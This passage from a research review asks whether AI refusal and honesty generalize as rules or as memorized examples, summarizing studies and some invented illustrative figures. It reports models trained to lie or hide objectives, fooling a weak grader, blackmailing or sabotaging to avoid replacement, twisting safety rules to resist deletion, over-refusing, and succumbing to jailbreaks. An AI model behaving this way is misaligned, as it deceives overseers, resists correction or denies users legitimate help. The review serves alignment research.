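Evidence from later training also suggests that a model can recognize harm without refusing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models whose refusals had weakened after further training on 100 harmless examples. They estimated from each layer's activity how strongly it favored words of refusal over words of compliance. The refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal had become stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. So few examples could hardly supply everything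 the model knew about harm, so they probably reconnected refusal to knowledge that was still there. Both studies support one of the earlier explanations for failures on unfamiliar requests, that the model recognizes the harm but complies anyway.

### Memorization and the curvature of the loss

Another approach looks for memorization in the weights themselves. It uses curvature, which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in some direction. Near a point where the loss is lowest, a small change in the weights raises it by about:

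change in loss = ½ × curvature × (size of change)²

If the curvature in a direction is 8, a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.04. If the curvature is 0.08, the same change raises it by 0.0004, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

A memorized passage produces high curvature when measured alone, because a slight change to the weights that store it can stop the model from reciting it correctly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) explain that such passages look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples because each depends on its own directions in weight space, which hardly affect the others, while general mechanisms affect many examples at once.

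Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. A general mechanism has a curvature of 2 for every example, so its average is 2. A memorized passage has a curvature of 100 for its own example and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. The memorized passage has 50 times the general mechanism's curvature on its own example, but only one-twentieth of the general mechanism's curvature on average.

Merullo and colleagues used this difference to edit OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They split certain weights in three of its layers into components, ranked these by average curvature, and kept the highest-ranked ones that made up 60% of the total. They removed the rest and tested what the model could still do.

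| Task | Share of original score kept | Example, score before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4, 81.2 |
| Answering questions with a source provided | 93–99% | Trivia with an article: 76.0, 72.0 |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% | PopQA questions: 80.7, 59.8 |
| Arithmetic-heavy math | 66–74% | School word problems: 67.5, 44.7 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9, 3.4 |

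The edit nearly eliminated recitation, but logical reasoning survived. Arithmetic errors could be very specific. On a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. This fits the gaps that Hu and colleagues found in models' knowledge of addition, though the low-curvature components might also contain a precise calculation method that few inputs use.

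Low average curvature shows that few examples depend on a component, which is not quite the same as memorization. The edit mostly preserved common facts, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on the chief executives of companies by 78%. The model had presumably memorized both kinds of fact, but it had seen the common ones more often.

No published study appears to have tested refusals or honesty by removing these components. The tests of factual recall don't measure honesty, because a model that has lost a fact can still honestly say it doesn't know. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so even a general rule for refusing them might show little curvature when averaged over such text. If removing the components made a model stop refusing, the result could mean either that its refusals relied on stored examples or that the researchers had measured curvature on the wrong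 data.

That choice of data affects the results. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on data with 10% of the labels wrong, so it had to memorize the errors. In one late layer, high-curvature directions separated general knowledge from memorized errors well when the researchers measured curvature on correctly labeled images, but less well when they included the errors. The layer also mattered. In another experiment, they made the classifier memorize images of random noise. When they kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all its accuracy on real images but had less than 30% accuracy on the noise. No such separation was possible in the last layer.

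Other researchers have measured the curvature of refusal without testing for memorization. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safe behavior depends on a few directions with sharp curvature, which would explain why it is fragile. Guo and colleagues also found that the curvature was concentrated. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals and 27% for science questions. But after safety training, the highest curvature in most layers was about a hundredth of what it had been, so curvature can be concentrated without being sharp. Neither result favors a rule over stored examples. Refusals resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do, and that similarity alone might concentrate the curvature.

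### Why training might prefer a general solution

Several sets of weights can fit the same training examples, so researchers can also ask which set training tends to reach and why. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on bad examples from a narrow domain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a simple loss of refusals, where the model helps with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model may, for example, give malicious answers to innocent questions.

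Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared this general solution with a narrow one. Take a model trained to give bad medical advice. It could learn to behave badly everywhere, or only when the question is medical. Ordinary training tends to produce the general version. To get the narrow version, the researchers added a penalty, called a KL divergence loss, for changing the model's responses outside the training subject. They then compared the two solutions in three ways:

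- **Training loss:** how well each solution fits the bad examples
- **Efficiency:** how large a change in the weights it needs to fit them well
- **Stability:** how quickly the fit gets worse when random changes are made to the learned weights.

The general solution did better on all three. It had a lower loss even on the narrow task, which is perhaps surprising, since both solutions are supposed to give bad medical advice. This may be because the narrow solution has to detect whether a question is medical and sometimes gets this wrong. The loss for each response is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the training response, so it becomes very large when p is close to zero.

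Suppose the general solution always gives the bad advice a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.69. The narrow solution gives the bad advice a probability of 0.6 on 95% of questions, but only 0.001 on the 5% it fails to recognize as medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is also higher, at 0.83, so training would favor the general solution.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule for one narrow task and found no strong runs that fit the training data equally well but behaved better on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the weight directions behind the broad misbehavior have about seven times the total curvature of comparable random ones. By the averaging argument, this suggests that the model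 uses these directions for many inputs, rather than to memorize bad examples.

However, emergent misalignment may be less robust than these results imply. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, though this depended largely on the length of the responses. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misbehavior and recovery. A comparison between general and narrow solutions should therefore match the training responses for length and style as well as content.

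The same method could test safe behavior. A developer could start with a model that has had no safety training and teach one copy to refuse requests for help with forgery. A second copy would get the same examples, plus a penalty for changing its responses to requests about anything else. Suppose the first copy also began to refuse requests about poison, and its solution had a lower loss, needed a smaller change to the model and withstood random changes better. There would then be reason to expect training to favor general refusal. If the second copy's narrow solution did better on these measures, the developer should expect to need examples of every kind of harm.

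So far the comparison has shown a preference for general solutions only in bad behavior, and good behavior might differ. A model could pick up a simple idea of a villain from fiction and online argument, but deciding when to refuse requires finer distinctions. A general solution also might not be useful, since refusing everything is a general rule too. The developer would need to include harmless requests about forgery to find out whether training tends to produce a general rule about harm.

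### One mechanism, several explanations

Even a shared mechanism that training clearly favors might implement the wrong rule. The rule "refuse if a weapon is mentioned" could also produce a single refusal direction and an efficient, stable solution, so a tester would still need to ask questions like the one about medieval swords.

The mechanism might also collect the outputs of many narrow triggers, like the two detectors in the earlier example. One trigger might respond to the word "kill" and another to descriptions of break-ins, each learned from a handful of training requests. If they all led to the same refusal, someone who measured only the activity just before the response would see one signal and might conclude that the model had one rule.

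A developer could add internal measurements to the slang experiment. Suppose the copy trained on harmless slang questions refuses fewer harmful slang requests than the copy that saw no slang. If its harmfulness signal at the end of those requests is also weaker, the new examples have probably made the model worse at detecting harm in slang. If only the later refusal signal is weaker, the model still detects the harm but is less likely to refuse. A removal test on the most similar harmless questions would show whether the refusal signal depends on those individual examples.

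## Whether honesty generalizes as a rule

Tests of honesty often mix three things: being correct, admitting ignorance, and not asserting what one believes to be false. A model that repeats a wrong date it learned for a battle is mistaken but honest, while one that knows the right date and gives another to please a user is lying. The rule and exemplar accounts make different predictions for each part of honesty.

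| | Model with a rule | Model that relies on stored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Being correct | Correct if it has learned the fact | Correct on questions close to text it has seen |
| Admitting ignorance | Admits it on any topic where it lacks the answer | Admits it on questions like those it learned to decline, even if it knows the answer |
| Not asserting what it believes false | Keeps to its beliefs in new settings and under pressure | Truthful in settings like those in training, unpredictable elsewhere |

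Correctness is the least useful of the three for telling the accounts apart, because even a model with a rule has to memorize facts.

### Admitting ignorance

To follow the rule "say so if you don't know", a model needs some internal estimate of what it knows. Without one, it could still learn which kinds of questions usually get the reply "I'm not sure", such as predictions about the future and questions about invented people. It would then seem honest on many tests but make up an answer when asked about an obscure river. "I'm not sure" can become tied to superficial features of a question, just as a fixed refusal can.

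One check is which answers the model's new admissions of ignorance replace. If the model has learned to recognize when it doesn't know the answer, they should mostly replace wrong answers. If it has only learned to decline more often, they should replace right and wrong answers alike.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed for this check. The researchers trained three open models to decline unsafe requests and questions the models couldn't answer, and varied the order of the two kinds of training. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The fourth column divides the fall in wrong answers by the rise in refusals. That ratio would be about 24% if the model declined extra questions at random.

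| Added training | Trivia: correct | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: declined | Fall in wrong answers ÷ rise in refusals | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | – | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 49 | 59.6 |
| Safety only | 48.5 | 19.2 | 32.3 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 | 58 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 35 | 74.8 |
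| Both mixed together | 37.9 | 14.2 | 47.9 | 18 | 16.0 |

Safety training alone made Llama decline more trivia questions, but almost all the added refusals replaced correct answers. Knowledge training followed by safety training worked best. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the same order gave ratios of 98% and 93%, meaning that wrong answers fell by nearly as much as refusals rose. We would expect this if a model had learned a general rule to decline when it doesn't know the answer, although it could get a similar result by learning which kinds of trivia it tends to get wrong.

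Son and colleagues suggest that training on safety first suppresses responses in general. That doesn't fit Llama very well, because with safety training alone it refused only 12.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The high refusal rate appeared after the knowledge training that followed. The safety data also taught the model to avoid needless refusals, and that lesson may have lasted better when safety training came last.

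The researchers then tested whether refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety share a mechanism. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which nobody can supply, and another for a real person's private number. Each of these had its own harmless, answerable counterpart. Subtracting the model's activity on the counterparts from its activity on these prompts gave one direction for ignorance and one for safety. The two directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Each direction had its own controls, so the similarity can't come from subtracting a common average, though that might explain the similarity in the work of Joad and colleagues.

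The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe counterparts also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the questions and tested on the requests reached only 58–63%, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed much more sharply in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then the specific grounds for it.

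Like other refusal directions measured just before the response, the shared part may only reflect preparation to decline, so it isn't evidence for a rule over stored examples. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six tested models handled as intended, which excludes cases where a model gets one kind of refusal right but not the other.

### Rewriting the examples that matter

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, changed what models learned about admitting ignorance by editing a small part of their training data. They used influence functions to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on 300 admissions of ignorance, mostly in response to questions that had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They then selected 2.5% of the data from the top or bottom of the ranking, kept those examples' questions, replaced the answers with varied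 admissions of ignorance, and retrained the model from the start.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting them worked in all four models. OLMo2-7B initially abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting examples from the top of the ranking raised this to 59.7%, and rewriting examples from the bottom raised it to 63.3%. Rewriting random examples raised it only to 50.2%.

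The model mostly became readier to say it didn't know, rather than better at recognizing unanswerable questions. Its overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain barely changed (70.1% before the bottom-ranked examples were rewritten, 70.0% after), while the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%. These figures imply that it abstained on roughly 24% of answerable questions, up from 11%. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity stayed at about 1 and its threshold fell from about 0.6 to 0.2.

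The gains were also largest for the two kinds of question used to choose the examples, and much smaller for subjective questions and questions that lacked necessary context. Luo and colleagues count this as a strength, because the edit did not make the model decline everything. But a general rule about unanswerable questions should have helped more with the questions that lacked context.

The same method worked for safety refusals, with new target responses and safety-specific replies. Rewriting top-ranked examples raised OLMo2-7B's score on one set of harmful requests from 79.2% to 88.0%. But its XSTest score fell from 51.6% to 25.2%, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal. Rewriting random examples instead left the XSTest score at 50.4%. The experiment did not test whether training a model to admit ignorance makes it refuse harmful requests.

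### Establishing what a model believes

A tester can usually judge a refusal from the request and the reply, but to identify a lie, the tester must also know what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore ask each question twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. A response counts against the model if it contradicts the neutral answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In one pair, a model correctly said that a member of a celebrity family had gone to prison, then denied it when playing the family's publicist.

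The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure the benchmark uses, including requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and questions that test whether a model will stand by a falsehood it told earlier. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so knowing more did not by itself make them say what they knew. The models date from early 2025 or before.

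A neutral answer is still only indirect evidence of belief. In the blog post *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. They give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which might be lying, might now believe the claim, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning.

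Role-play also makes lies harder to identify, because a model playing a publicist may answer as the character would, with no intention to mislead. Smith and Chughtai (2025) raise this as a difficulty for testing lie detectors. It affects even careful labels. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review apparent lies with full information about how they arose, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

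### Training honesty in one setting and testing it in another

Several experiments nevertheless show that honesty can transfer. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, used five settings in which models said things they believed to be false. In three of them, the researchers had trained the models to lie. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest responses from 27% to 65%. Training only on honest self-reports about subjects unrelated to the lies raised it to 52%.

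Such gains could occur because further training weakens the trained-in lying, without making the model more inclined to tell the truth. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes a model that stopped following its trained-in objective after it was trained to admit mistakes. Training on general instruction data had very similar effects. An experiment on models trained to be dishonest therefore needs a comparison with fine-tuning unrelated to honesty.

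Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, avoided this problem by putting the secret in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked. In the rest, it gave a right answer and confirmed it. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as obtaining a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the objective secret.

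When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one, and falsely admitted it in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. These tasks looked nothing like the training conversations, so resemblance to them alone is a poor explanation for the fine-tuned model's honesty.

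In an even more informative experiment, Li and colleagues chose questions so hard that GPT-4.1 always got them wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. One version of the training data had the model call that answer true, in line with its apparent belief, and another had it call the answer false, in line with the facts. Training that matched the model's belief preserved much of the transfer, while training that matched the facts lost most of it. Because both versions used the same questions and stock phrases, a learned phrase can't explain this difference, but a rule about reporting one's beliefs can.

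One weakness of the hidden-objective test is that admitting the objective also means disobeying the prompt. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the fine-tuned model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

Transfer also depends on where the wrong answers come from. Chaurasia, Tan and Li's follow-up, *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, compared training on wrong answers the model would never give with training on its own mistakes. In the test, the model was given a right or wrong answer as if it were its own, told to argue for it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The score was the rate at which the model admitted a mistake after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. The model trained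 on answers it would never give scored 48 points, while the one trained on its own mistakes scored 5, no better than the original model.

Without the instruction to conceal, all three models reliably admitted errors, so a test that left it out would have missed the difference between them. However, training on supplied errors made the model much less accurate. It got 48% of factual questions wrong in a set chosen because the original model could answer them, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes.

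One plausible explanation is that a model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them teaches it to contradict its beliefs. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes the model made often with ones it made only occasionally, and found almost no difference in transfer. The study used one model and mostly one training run, so the question remains open.

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate report after its main answer, listing what it should have done and whether it had done it. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, scoring the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affected the main answer's score. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

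That figure includes runs in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it hid depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if it broke them in 40% of runs, and 44% if it broke them in only 10%. GPT-5 Thinking also confessed fairly well before this training, and the remaining failures mostly came from confusion, so some of the improvement may reflect more thorough reports. In a harder test, the model learned to fool a weak grader with its main answers. As it did, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation.

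Recognizing lies has transferred less well. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, training them on half of the kinds of lie and testing them on the other half. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a truthful response, where guessing gives 0.5. Training raised this score from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but it reached only 0.70–0.75 on new ones, barely better than without training. A model trained on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII art did well on deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve pretended inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did, as one would expect on the exemplar account.

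Dishonesty may not generalize as a single trait. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually affected other tasks in nearly the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the model's existing knowledge made it only slightly more dishonest on unrelated tasks.

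### A test with admitted mistakes

Suppose a developer trains a model to admit mistakes in coding and wants to know whether it will admit them elsewhere. The training set has 500 conversations in which the model's code has a bug and the model admits it when asked, and 500 in which the code works and the model stands by it. The developer includes only bugs that the model can identify in a fresh conversation, so that each admission matches what the model believes. Before training, the model should have denied many of these bugs, because otherwise there is little dishonesty to correct. The wording of the admissions varies so that the model is less likely to learn a stock apology.

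The first new setting is medical advice. The model has told a user that an adult can safely take 10 grams of paracetamol a day, although in separate conversations it consistently gives the limit as 4 grams. When the user asks whether the advice was right, a model that follows the rule "admit what you believe was a mistake" answers that it was wrong.

The prediction for the exemplar model depends on its other training data. Suppose earlier training included 500 medical conversations in which the model stood by correct advice. Suppose also that a difference in topic adds 2 to the distance between conversations, and a difference in whether the model was right adds another 2. With c = 1, the exemplar model would admit 87% of its coding mistakes but only 47% of its medical ones. This is the partial-exposure test with topic as the distractor.

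The developer then adds pressure. In one version, the user has already told the family that the advice was safe and begs the model not to change it. In another, the prompt states that any reported error will count as a failed task. Each test also includes correct advice, since a model that apologizes whenever anyone questions it would otherwise get a perfect score. These are invented results, in percent:

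| Situation | Admits a mistake when wrong | Admits a mistake when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 94 | 4 | 90 |
| Medical advice | 85 | 10 | 75 |
| Medical advice, user wants it to be right | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Medical advice, admission fails the task | 22 | 3 | 19 |
| Coding, admission fails the task | 25 | 2 | 23 |

Here the change of topic matters much less than whether admitting a mistake has a downside for the model, which has almost the same effect in coding as in medicine. The model may have learned the narrower rule "admit mistakes when nothing is at stake", or a general rule that its aim of finishing the task overrides. To test whether willingness to admit mistakes despite a downside transfers between topics, researchers could train the model on such admissions in coding alone, then repeat the medical tests. Testing a copy fine-tuned on ordinary coding conversations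 would show how much of any change comes from further training alone.

The developer should also test the opposite pressure, with a user who insists that correct advice was wrong. If the model admits a mistake it didn't make, its earlier admissions may have been attempts to agree with the user. The developer can then ask about the paracetamol limit again in a new conversation, and again in the pressured one in a form that carries no penalty. If the model gives 4 grams in both, its denial was probably a lie. If it gives 10 grams only in the pressured conversation, the pressure may have changed what it believes there, and the test can't show whether it was dishonest.

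## Training on reasons compared with training on examples

Most of the training described so far shows a model what to do. A developer can also explain why, either in the responses the model learns from or in documents about the principles it should follow. Large developers publish these principles in a model spec, a written description of how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI expressed interest in training methods that teach models why its principles matter.

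### Why reasons might help

The case for training on reasons can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

- Demonstrations of good behavior fit more than one rule, so they leave open what the model should do in new situations.
- A stated reason fits fewer of those rules.
- A model that learns to give the reason also learns to decide by it.
- So a model taught reasons should behave better in unfamiliar situations than one taught by demonstrations alone.

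The first premise is the problem of the weapon rule, which fits the same refusals as the rule about harm.

The second premise can be put in terms of probability. For a learner choosing between the harm rule and the weapon rule:

odds after n examples = odds before × (probability of an example under the harm rule ÷ its probability under the weapon rule)ⁿ

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4 for the harm rule against the weapon rule. A refused question about pipe bombs is equally probable under both rules, so 10,000 such refusals leave the odds unchanged. But suppose a refusal includes the remark "this could get someone killed", which is ten times as probable under the harm rule as under the weapon rule. Two such refusals move the odds to 25 to 1 in favor of the harm rule. A single answered question about kitchen knives would rule out the weapon rule, but only a developer who had thought of that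 rule would know to include the question. Reasons should therefore help most where the developer can't foresee the wrong generalizations.

The third premise is the weakest, because a model might learn to write good reasons as a matter of style while something else determines what it does. In Kim and Kim's experiment, reason-only refusals reduced over-refusal, which gives the premise some support, but those were short replies to single requests.

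### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared the two kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it works on its own and can reach its goal by unethical means. In the blackmail test, it reads company emails, learns that an engineer plans to replace it, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. The misalignment rate is the share of test runs in which the model takes the harmful action available to it, here averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

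The researchers first wrote scenarios similar to these tests and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on them had surprisingly little effect. They then had the model write responses with added system prompt instructions, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. These responses showed the same good behavior but contained more reasoning about ethics.

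| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior | 30 million | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

The researchers got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the drop from 15% to 3%. But the comparison isn't purely between reasons and no reasons, since a sample response from the plain set refuses to sabotage a competitor because it "would compromise my integrity". The responses in the other set differ mainly in reasoning at greater length.

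The plain demonstrations may also have had a weak effect because most of them were close to what the model would have written anyway, which left it little to learn. They were apparently the model's own responses with the bad ones filtered out, and Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of test runs. Responses written under special instructions would differ more from its usual output, so they might have taught it more even if reasons had no special value.

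In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, one user responsible for a power grid's security asks whether to let automated defenses act more often without human approval. The model doesn't use tools, and its own survival is not at stake. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice matched about 85 million tokens of test-like data.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted a response for each example, and a fresh copy then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The unrewritten advice presumably contained reasons too, since Claude had been told to respond in line with the constitution. If so, giving reasons isn't enough, and the gain depends on which reasons the response gives or on something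 else that the rewriting changed.

### Why training close to the test weakens the test

A test of safe behavior is useful because it helps predict how a model will behave in many situations that nobody tested. Training on near copies of the test can make those predictions unreliable.

In the exemplar model, suppose that earlier training gives a model a 22% chance of misbehaving both in a blackmail test and in an unrelated situation where it could falsify a safety log. In each case, the summed similarity is 78 to examples of good behavior and 22 to examples of bad behavior. The developer adds 1,000 good examples at distance 1 from the blackmail test and distance 6 from the safety log situation. With c = 1, the chance of misbehaving falls to about 5% in the blackmail test but only to about 21% in the safety log situation. A model that had learned a general rule would improve on both, so the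 blackmail test no longer distinguishes the two models.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

In a broader automated assessment by Kutasov and colleagues, the model trained on the advice dataset had the best overall result for misaligned behavior, ahead of both models trained on test-like scenarios. Similarity in setting and format between the training data and the assessment can't easily explain this result.

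The advice was still partly related to the test. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them (a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests) and asking for relevant principles from the constitution. The users' dilemmas often involved breaking norms or avoiding oversight, so the lesson was similar to what the test measured, even though the situations were different.

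Another result suggests that the models had not learned to ignore irrelevant features. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer them. Yet behavior improved somewhat faster on the tests, which do involve tools. A model that already had a general rule should have gained nothing from unused tools. The varied prompts may account for part of the gain, but good behavior seems to have been partly tied to the format of an ordinary chat.

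### The same demonstrations with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the first two premises more directly by keeping the demonstrations identical and changing only the reasons. They added a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its spec.

In the researchers' simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which the model stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A preference for affordable things would explain these choices, and so would a preference for American things. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

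The copies generalized differently. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The one trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the behavior as a consequence of the value, because mentioning both in the same training data was not enough.

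This is good evidence that training on reasons can resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the model learned a rule rather than stored examples. If the documents taught the model to judge similarity mostly by price, a bus ticket would count as similar to cream cheese and a sports car as similar to Brie. A model that compared new items with the cheese examples would then give the same answers as one with a rule about price. Varying an irrelevant feature, such as the type of product, could help distinguish the two. A model with a rule about price should prefer the cheaper of two cars as strongly as the cheaper of two yogurts. A model that relies on stored examples should show a stronger preference between the yogurts, which are more like cheese, unless it judges similarity by price alone.

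### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then applied the method to two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. They fine-tuned the models on single exchanges in which the model behaved in line with a spec. In the test, the model handled email for a company, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misalignment rate (%) | Qwen3-32B: misalignment rate (%) |
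|---|---|---|
| Before | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its safety policy before it responds. This method also teaches reasons, so the table mostly compares two ways of teaching them. Training on documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning still did better than fine-tuning with written reasoning. This result matters to developers who would rather not train a model's reasoning directly, because doing so could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

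As with the advice dataset, the training material was close to the test. The spec dealt with self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The Decoder notes that the study covered only this form of misalignment and did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

The advantage also shrank with more data. The researchers varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models that had read the documents did better at every size, and needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a given misalignment rate. But with the largest datasets, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misalignment after fine-tuning on written reasoning alone. The documents may therefore help a model reach a general solution with fewer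 examples rather than lead it to a different one. A harder test might show a difference between the methods, because neither had room to improve on this one. Each data point also came from a single training run.

### Written rules, explanations and cases

A spec can list rules without comment or explain the purpose behind them. A model may learn to recite a written rule without using it to decide what to do. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules and was about as long as the second. The training data for each spec contained the same number of tokens.

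Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. They differed more in what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model twists its own safety policy to justify causing harm. For example, a model might argue that because its deletion is irreversible, a rule against irreversible actions permits it to resist.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B (%) |
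|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

Explanations would help if they told the model which features a rule is about. For example, someone who knows that the rule on irreversible actions exists to keep humans in control can see that it does not protect an AI from its operators. Vague principles did not have this advantage. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than telling the model to behave like an ethical human.

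*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that models learn more from cases. It compares a short safety code plus a few illustrative cases with a detailed code that defines 12 categories of harm. The terms in the title come from law, where statutes state general rules and precedents show how courts have applied them.

They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on the same 500 harmful requests and varied only the responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. In one attack, another model keeps revising the request until it works. The other attack rewords the request persuasively.

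| Training responses | Llama-3-8B: revised | Llama-3-8B: reworded | Deepthought-8B: revised | Deepthought-8B: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Fixed refusal | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from the detailed code | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from the short code and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Models trained with cases resisted attacks better than models trained with the detailed code in every column, and they were also more helpful on harmless requests. Models with the fixed refusal resisted attacks even better in three of the four columns, but they refused harmless requests far more often.

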